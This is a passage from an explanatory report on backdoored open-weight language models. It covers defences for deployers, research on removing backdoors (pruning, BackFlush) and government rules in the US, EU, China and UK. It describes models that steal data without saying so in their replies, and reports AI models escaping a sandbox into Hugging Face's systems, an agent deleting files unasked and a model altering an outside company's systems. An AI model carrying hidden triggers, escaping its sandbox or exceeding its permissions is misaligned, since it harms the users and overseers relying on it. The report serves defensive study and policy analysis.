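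Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that corrected weights may arrive long after a new threat appears. They recommend several layers of protection that a deployer can change quickly, including input and output filters, access restrictions, request limits, and human oversight. This makes sense for backdoors, since a company can block an internet address in minutes but may never be able to repair the weights. Later papers in the series will cover the systems built around a model, presumably including agents' permissions.

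On December 1, NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring a model's risks and reducing them through training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), by Scale AI, which contributed to the tools, reports that the company lowered one NVIDIA model's score on a test of dangerous requests from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is better. This result is useful against misuse but is not evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

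Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at Concentric AI, argues for limiting an agent's access in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), because filters and other controls on a model's behaviour make bad outcomes rarer but never eliminate them. The company decides which documents, systems and credentials an agent can reach, so it can keep the agent from leaking a file by denying it access.

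Under the principle of least privilege, every person and program gets only the access its task requires. The software company could give its coding agent access to one project at a time, with temporary credentials that work only for that project. The agent should also have its own account instead of using a programmer's. The company can then tell from its records whether the agent or the programmer took an action, and can block the agent without locking out the programmer.

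The agent's machine should also block all outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses, such as the company's own store of approved software packages. In ProjectDiscovery's attack, the weights contained only a pointer to a web address, so such a rule would probably have stopped the agent from fetching the payload.

The agent should also run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching the rest of the computer. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security recommends this for open-weight models. But sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of one and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI now combines sandboxes with separate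 virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet, and monitors every internal use of a model that has tools.

The company should treat whatever the agent reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. For generated code, this means the agent cannot approve its own changes. Automatic security checks run first, then a programmer reviews the code. A second AI model can help with the review, but it should come from a different base model, because two models built from the same base might share a backdoor.

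The company can filter both the coding model's inputs and its outputs. Before a prompt reaches the model, the company could replace its customers' names with neutral labels. This would keep the bank's name from triggering a backdoor, although file names or internal addresses might still identify the bank. An output filter can look for passwords and private records. It has to check the agent's commands as well as its replies, because the replies of SilentCall's poisoned models never mentioned the theft.

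Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, making a payment or releasing software to customers, should wait for a person's approval. This works only if such requests are rare, because someone who has to approve 200 harmless commands a day will soon stop reading them.

Finally, the company should log every prompt, output and command with the hash of the model in use, and store the logs where the agent cannot change them. If somebody later publishes a trigger for that model, the company can search the logs for it and see what the agent did next. Somebody also has to review the logs before then. Lorica writes that nobody appears to have noticed the Hugging Face break-in for days.

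These measures take time and make the agent less convenient, but they also help against accidental failures. Lorica mentions reports of an agent that deleted users' files without being asked.

### Running the model in-house or using a hosted service

Supporters of open weights point out that a company that runs a model itself keeps its data in-house, and that no provider can alter or retire the model. A contract with a hosting provider can limit what happens to the company's data, but the provider may still have to disclose that data to a court or government. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, cites the US CLOUD Act, which can apply to data held by any provider subject to US law.

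Fixed weights also save the company repeated testing, since a customer of a hosted model may have to test it again after every update.

None of this protects against a backdoor in the weights. Keeping the weights fixed even leaves a backdoor in place until the company acts, whereas a provider that discovers one can replace the model for all its customers at once.

A good provider also does security work that a self-hosting company must do itself. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists some of this work, including access controls, monitoring, maintenance, handling vulnerabilities, and complying with privacy and data breach rules. A small company without security staff may well do this work worse than a provider would, and a badly protected server is more likely to cause a data leak than a backdoor is.

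| Danger | In-house model | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| An outside provider reads or discloses the prompts | Protected | Depends on the contract and the law |
| The model changes or disappears | Protected | Depends on the provider |
| Somebody alters the stored weights | The company must guard them | The provider must guard them |
| The original weights contain a backdoor | The company can scan the weights, but must act on any finding | The customer can test only inputs and outputs; the provider can fix the model for everyone |
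| An agent misuses its tools | Not protected | Not protected |

A hosted service can also run an open-weight model, but the customer then gives up control of its data and may still not be certain which weights the service uses. Some services gave answers inconsistent with the models they advertised.

Self-hosting makes the most sense when the data is very sensitive and the company has the staff to protect it. Self-hosting the summariser can remove nearly all the risk of theft, because the machine needs no internet connection. For the coding agent, limits on credentials and network access matter far more than who owns the server.

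### Trying to remove a backdoor

A company that holds the weights could also try to remove a possible backdoor before using the model. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. This often fails because the model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so the fine-tuning does little to change whatever the trigger activates. The backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment remained after much more elaborate safety training.

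Another idea is pruning, which deletes part of a model. Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to destroy a backdoor before it destroyed the model's general abilities, because they thought the backdoor would occupy a small part of the weights while general abilities would be spread widely over them. They pruned their backdoored models in five ways, removing up to 90% of the weights or components each method targeted, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

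| Backdoor and pruning | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals, no pruning | 21% | About 58% |
| Stops refusals, 50% of attention heads removed | 10% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusals, 50% of feed-forward layers removed | 7% | 43–45% |
| Stops refusals, 50% of individual weights removed | 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone, no pruning | 46% | 58% |
| Negative tone, 50% of components removed | 26% | 44% |
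| Negative tone, 90% removed | 61–81% | 24% |

(Attention heads and feed-forward layers are the two main kinds of component in a language model.)

Removing half the components at least halved the success rate of the backdoors that stop refusals, but it also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 58% to 44%, a loss of about 40% of its margin over guessing. The only version that nearly eliminated these backdoors scored little better than guessing, so it may fail to give harmful answers only because it can no longer give good answers to anything.

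Pruning weakened the backdoors that make a model negative only about as fast as it reduced the model's ability. At 90% pruning, these backdoors succeeded more often than before, which shows that heavier pruning isn't always safer. The rise doesn't prove that the backdoors themselves grew stronger, because a model this badly damaged may write strange text for many reasons.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report much better results with a dedicated method. It has three stages:

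1. Train the suspect model and a clean one on some new, artificial triggers. If the suspect model starts with a clearly lower error, treat it as backdoored, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily.
2. Teach the suspect model some harmless extra material, in this case science questions, while continuing to train it on ordinary clean data.
3. Make it unlearn the extra material. The researchers found that this also weakened the original backdoor.

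For the third stage they record *h*₀, the list of numbers that represents the extra material inside the model, and then train the model to reduce

*L* = (error on clean data) + 1 − cos(*h*, −*h*₀)

where *h* is the current version of that list. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. At the start *h* equals *h*₀, the cosine is −1 and the last two terms add up to 2. They reach 0 when *h* points the opposite way.

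Rachapudi and colleagues compared BackFlush with seven other methods on versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the three models.

| Method | How it works | Attack success rate left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 93–99% |
| W2SDefense | Trains the model to imitate a clean one | 44–60% |
| SANDE | Looks for a stand-in for the trigger, then trains away its effect | 47–57% |
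| Information Conflicts | Merges in weights meant to conflict with the backdoor | 36–50% |
| Fine-Mixing | Blends the model with a clean one, then fine-tunes it | 27–35% |
| BEEAR | Finds internal changes that cause harmful behaviour and trains the model to resist them | 30–33% |
| Model merging | Combines the weights of several models | 20–27% |
| Locphylax | Plants known triggers, then removes them | 13–27% |
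| BackFlush | Teaches harmless material, then removes it | 0.7–1% |

BackFlush also left the models' accuracy on clean questions almost unchanged and made them only slightly worse at predicting ordinary stories. But the researchers planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, and all the triggers were fixed pieces of text, such as typing errors or repeated words. They did not test backdoors triggered by a topic or type of customer, or backdoors planted by editing the weights directly. They also retrained the models on the clean dataset they had used when planting the backdoors, which a real deployer would not have. They did not compare BackFlush with ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset, so it is unclear how much the teaching and unlearning contributed.

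The paper also gives inconsistent model sizes. Its description of the experiments lists versions of Llama and Qwen with about 1 billion weights, but its results table lists versions with 8 billion and 7 billion. BackFlush also needs a clean model for its first stage, and a deployer who has a clean version of the same model could usually deploy that instead.

A success rate of 1% might still be too high for a coding agent. If the bank's programmers sent it 500 requests, they could expect about five planted flaws.

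The biggest difficulty is that a deployer cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. After treating a suspect model, the software company would not know whether it had removed a backdoor, weakened one, or retrained a model that never had one. It might reasonably try such a method if no other model can do the job. But it would have to repeat its tests, because the weights would have changed, and it should not relax the limits on the agent.

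### A replacement that has been rehearsed

The safest response to finding a backdoor is to stop using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee, whose joint investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, warns that replacing a model and its derivatives can take months. It compares the problem to removing Chinese telecommunications equipment from American networks, which the US government later paid for under a $5 billion programme.

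Companies do switch models, for example to cut costs. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The German software company SAP replaced expensive models in some of its products with cheaper open-weight ones. Both companies could choose when to switch, but a company that has just learned of a backdoor in its model cannot.

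The software company should therefore prepare before anything goes wrong. It needs a list of every product that uses the model, including fine-tuned and quantized copies, and a second model that it has already screened. The second model must not be derived from the first. Someone who replaced Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2, for example, might only have switched to a model derived from Kimi K2.5. The company also needs a saved set of programming tasks with minimum scores, so it can quickly tell whether the second model is good enough.

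An untested plan to switch to a second model may fail because that model needs different prompts, runs too slowly on the company's machines or misuses one of its tools. The company can test the plan by switching a small team to the second model for a day every few months and recording how long the change takes.

On the day it learns of a backdoor, the company would:

1. Cut off the agent's network access and cancel its credentials, which should take minutes.
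2. Save the model file and the logs for investigators.
3. Switch to the second model, starting with the products that have the most access.
4. Search the logs for the trigger and for commands that nobody requested.
5. Review the code the old model wrote, beginning with customers who match the trigger.

The last step, finding and repairing code the model has already written, may take the longest. Replacing the model doesn't fix the code already running at the bank, and the company can find that code only if it has recorded which model wrote it.

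## What governments require and propose

A company may also have to replace a model because a government forbids its use, even if no one has found a backdoor in it. The table compares the main rules in four jurisdictions as of early December 2026. None of these rules requires anyone to search a model's weights for a backdoor.

| | Who the rules bind | What they must test | Open weights | Backdoors |
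|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Civilian agencies and their contractors, which may not use DeepSeek | Nothing; voluntary tests cover hacking ability | Reportedly outside the voluntary tests | The order behind the tests doesn't mention them |
| European Union | Developers that offer general-purpose models there | Models with "systemic risk", for serious dangers | Exempt from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Not named, but rules for high-risk systems cover poisoning |
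| China | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China | Answers and samples of training data, before launch | The state promotes them | A voluntary framework lists them as a risk |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, under a general AI law | Nothing; AISI tests some models | AISI tests them too | A voluntary code covers data poisoning |

### The American testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government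 helps choose these partners so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals. It covers hacking but not biology, and it does not mention open weights or backdoors.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that White House officials told leading AI companies on August 4 that US tests of AI models would not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The government finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check how the exemption defines an open-weight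 model, or whether it covers a model that a developer first offers as a closed service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

The heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed an accord with Trump in September. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such controls might catch a backdoor being used at one of these companies, but they can't detect one in a published model running on somebody else's machine.

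### The case for testing open models too

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign in which Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a mistake, but argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from safety reviews.

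He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, deciding to publish them would free Meta from a review, although publication makes any fault harder to correct.

The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is only partly convincing, since the provider of a closed model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close an account. A better answer is to test a copy with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

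MacCarthy also doubts that the programme is really voluntary, because a company that refuses to cooperate might face export controls or other measures.

### Federal bans on DeepSeek

American agencies began banning DeepSeek long before the testing framework existed. A Pentagon agency started blocking it in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems later that year, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

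The broadest ban on DeepSeek so far is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It took effect on July 24, 2026, but the department did not publish it until October 20, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable search for such products, including among their subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days.

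An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, it can't do essential work without the product. NDTV Profit reports that DHS will review the order every year and that the order does not cover national security systems.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service, which stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand access to it. An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated machines would not send DeepSeek any data. DHS comes closest to mentioning backdoors when it warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). The evidence TechRadar quotes for this warning concerns flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not the weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy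 concerns could also apply to American models.

The order accounts for backdoors that a fine-tuned model may inherit from its parent. But a contractor can report only the ancestry it knows about, and most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

The administration has also considered less direct measures against Chinese models in general. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists sanctions on the developers, security warnings, and liability for American companies that host the models. Even without an outright ban, any of these could discourage companies from using Chinese models. The Decoder notes that such measures would also protect American developers from cheaper competitors.

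### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both compulsory testing and wider bans. None of the following proposals was law on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House on November 10; with two committees | NSA review of powerful models before release |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Introduced in the House on October 1; with one committee | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices or in software that agencies buy |
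| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan | A new regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | A similar regulator; advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | A similar regulator; government evaluators inside AI companies |

According to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations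 before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

These tests concern misuse. An agency with the weights and the training information could also look for backdoors, but MeriTalk does not list this among the purposes of the review. The deadline matters more for open weights than for a closed service, because the NSA's findings would be of little use if they came after the weights were published.

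Developers would also need a new review after substantially modifying a covered model. A closed developer could comply fairly easily, but thousands of outsiders can substantially modify an open-weight model, and the NSA could not review each version within 30 days.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all place their new regulator in the Commerce Department. They regard the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on liability, holding developers legally responsible when their models take unintended actions that harm others. None of the three would override stronger state laws. California already has one, which has required large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

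The CHINA FIREWALL Act instead bases its rules on where a model comes from, as did the earlier No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reported that the earlier bill would have barred agencies from using AI from companies tied to China or other foreign adversaries without special approval.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

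### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned three American companies:

- **Airbnb** uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It told the committees that closed models offered less flexibility.
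- **DoorDash** has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.
- **Anysphere**, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company buys access online (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. That figure excludes companies that run the weights themselves, but OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually price-conscious.

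The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren finds this part of their report vague and replies that any AI system could have hidden risks. DoorDash takes precautions that would make sense for a model from any country. It treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against their hashes and accepts only secure file formats.

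On misuse, the committees cite an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committees estimate that removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

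The chairmen make 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Yeni Şafak, these include:

- **Procurement.** Ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, extending the restrictions that now apply to DeepSeek.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Remove Chinese models from sensitive functions, and stop operators from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.
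- **Records.** Set a standard for documenting a model's origin and create an AI bill of materials.
- **Testing.** Evaluate Chinese models systematically.
- **Alternatives.** Start a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared facilities for evaluation.

In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security quoted, the same chairmen had favoured "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". The recommended procurement ban is broader and would apply equally to an isolated program that summarises public documents and a coding agent with an agency's passwords.

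The records would be useful whatever Congress decides about China. Under a proposed amendment on the House Committee on Rules website, for example, the Defense Department would receive a machine-readable bill of materials for an AI system within 48 hours of asking. The list would have to be detailed enough for the department to judge quickly how a newly discovered weakness affects the system.

### The European Union

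The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign ones. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, describes the model's architecture and use, and releases the model under a licence that lets everyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement once a user passes a certain size. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences have such a condition, so models under those licences would probably not qualify for the exemption.

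The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning abilities so advanced that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model (including with adversarial methods), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Protecting an open-weight model against theft matters little once its weights are published, but security during training could help prevent somebody from planting a backdoor.

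The threshold can miss capable open models. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of weights in use for each word fragment and by the number of fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but it has to act on its own initiative or on a warning from its scientific advisers.

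The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek R1 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released three days after the duties began.

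Under the EU's rules for model developers, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if, as a rule of thumb, it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Cursor would be well above that threshold, since its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2. ProjectDiscovery made its backdoored copy for under $50, which would put it far below the threshold. The rules therefore do not cover the cheapest way to plant a backdoor.

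The Act comes closest to addressing backdoors, a word it does not use, in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Makers of these systems must take suitable measures against the poisoning of training data and of ready-made models they build on. These rules would cover a backdoored model inside a loan system, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary programming assistants. The rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

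### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates AI services more strictly than published weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer text-generating AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and many need a security assessment before launch. A developer that only publishes weights for foreigners to download is largely outside these rules.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for the assessments. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data and test the model with at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000. Random sampling is a reasonable way to find common problems, such as banned political content, but a poor way to find a backdoor. If an attacker had hidden 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including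 any of them. The committee's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework lists the insertion of backdoors as a danger.

China's government also promotes open models as industrial policy. The House committees quote an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already had the weights could keep using them but might not get later corrections.

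The United Kingdom relies mainly on voluntary measures. AISI tests open and closed models, but it has no legal power to stop a release. The government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, which covers data poisoning, became the basis for the ETSI requirements described earlier.

### Judging a model by its origin

The American proposals contain two ways to decide which models are acceptable. A government can exclude models from certain countries, or it can test every model and exclude those that fail.

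Republican Senator Tom Cotton wants to ban Chinese models from government agencies and their contractors. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported by Semafor, he argues that the models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

Cotton is right about the limits of audits, but an auditor who can't rule out a topic-based trigger in a Chinese model can't rule one out in an American model either. A model's origin therefore helps in judging its risk only if Chinese models are more likely to contain a backdoor.

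With the scanner in the earlier example, which catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.21. A Chinese model that passes the scan is then safer than an unscanned American one, unless the odds for Chinese models were at least 4.75 times as high before the scan. If the scanner catches only 20% of backdoors, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.84, and the Chinese model is riskier if its odds were more than about 1.2 times as high before the scan. A buyer with a weaker audit therefore has to rely more on its beliefs about the supplier.

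Nobody has measured that difference or confirmed a backdoor in an official release from a major developer in either country. The best reason to expect a difference is that China's government has wide legal powers over its companies and a motive to spy on American agencies. That can justify a precautionary ban on Chinese models in intelligence systems or power grid controls, where a single backdoor could do enormous damage and the government can afford a more expensive model. It is a much weaker reason to keep them out of every federal contract.

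An origin rule also does not catch tampering after release. If an agency downloads an American model from an anonymous account that has added a backdoor, the model passes a rule that an untouched copy of a Qwen model fails. ProjectDiscovery and AISLE showed that anyone with the weights can make such a backdoored copy cheaply, and an American account can upload it as easily as a foreign one. An origin rule protects an agency from tampered copies only if the agency also checks signatures and hashes.

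Models with mixed ancestry are also hard to classify by country. Cursor, an American company, did most of the training for Composer 2, but a Chinese company trained the base model. A rule that also covers derivatives, like the DHS order, works only if suppliers disclose their base models or investigators can test for ancestry. Cursor did not disclose the base model when it launched Composer 2.

### Judging a model by test results

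A rule based on tests applies the same standard to everyone and can reward a good model from an unexpected source. In Booz Allen's study, for instance, the model with the fewest security flaws was Chinese. Such a rule also gives foreign developers a reason to make their models safer, which they would not have if their models were banned regardless of test results.

Evaluators can measure fairly reliably whether a model can hack, but they have no similarly reliable test for backdoors. A law requiring models to pass a backdoor test would create false confidence unless it also required auditors to show that they can find backdoors planted in test models.

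The tests also have to suit open-weight models. Just Security reports that CAISI has published five assessments of Chinese open-weight models and found their safeguards consistently weak. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking or online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This is a good reason not to offer the DeepSeek model unmodified to the public. But it is little help in judging which open-weight model would be more useful to a determined criminal, who would remove the safeguards anyway.

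Short deadlines are another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In that time, evaluators could run automated tests for jailbreaks and for attacks that take control of an agent, and a quick warning would help companies about to adopt the model. A serious search for backdoors would take longer. In one exercise described earlier, auditors spent 160 hours on five models and classified only one correctly.

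A government could use both kinds of rule, testing every sufficiently capable model for dangerous abilities before publication and requiring origin checks and behavioural tests for any model that its agencies use. It could then restrict foreign models only in the few systems where even a small chance of a backdoor is unacceptable.

### Whether bans stop malicious users

A ban on using a model works best against backdoors, because the user is the potential victim. A federal agency does not want to run a model that steals its data, so it will usually comply. With misuse, the user is the attacker and has no reason to comply.

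The Decoder makes this objection to an American ban on Chinese models. In the South Korean break-ins, for example, the attacker could still have used DeepSeek against banks in Seoul even if every American agency and contractor had stopped using it. The Decoder adds that a ban could also deprive defenders of useful tools.

MacCarthy argues that bans can be useful even if some people break them, as with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material. Most people get open weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. A ban would therefore make a dangerous model less convenient to obtain and keep ordinary businesses away from it.

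This would probably deter casual offenders, but a well-funded group could keep a copy it had downloaded, or get one abroad, and run it on its own machines. A ban is also far more effective before publication than afterwards, when the number of copies is unknown. This supports MacCarthy's main proposal, to include open models in reviews before release, more than relying on a later ban.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign developers and computing centres, and wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He proposes that every model, foreign or domestic, meet American safety requirements before its developer can offer it in the United States. A Chinese developer would then have a commercial reason to submit its model for testing. Under the current exemption, it can reach American customers without submitting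 the model.
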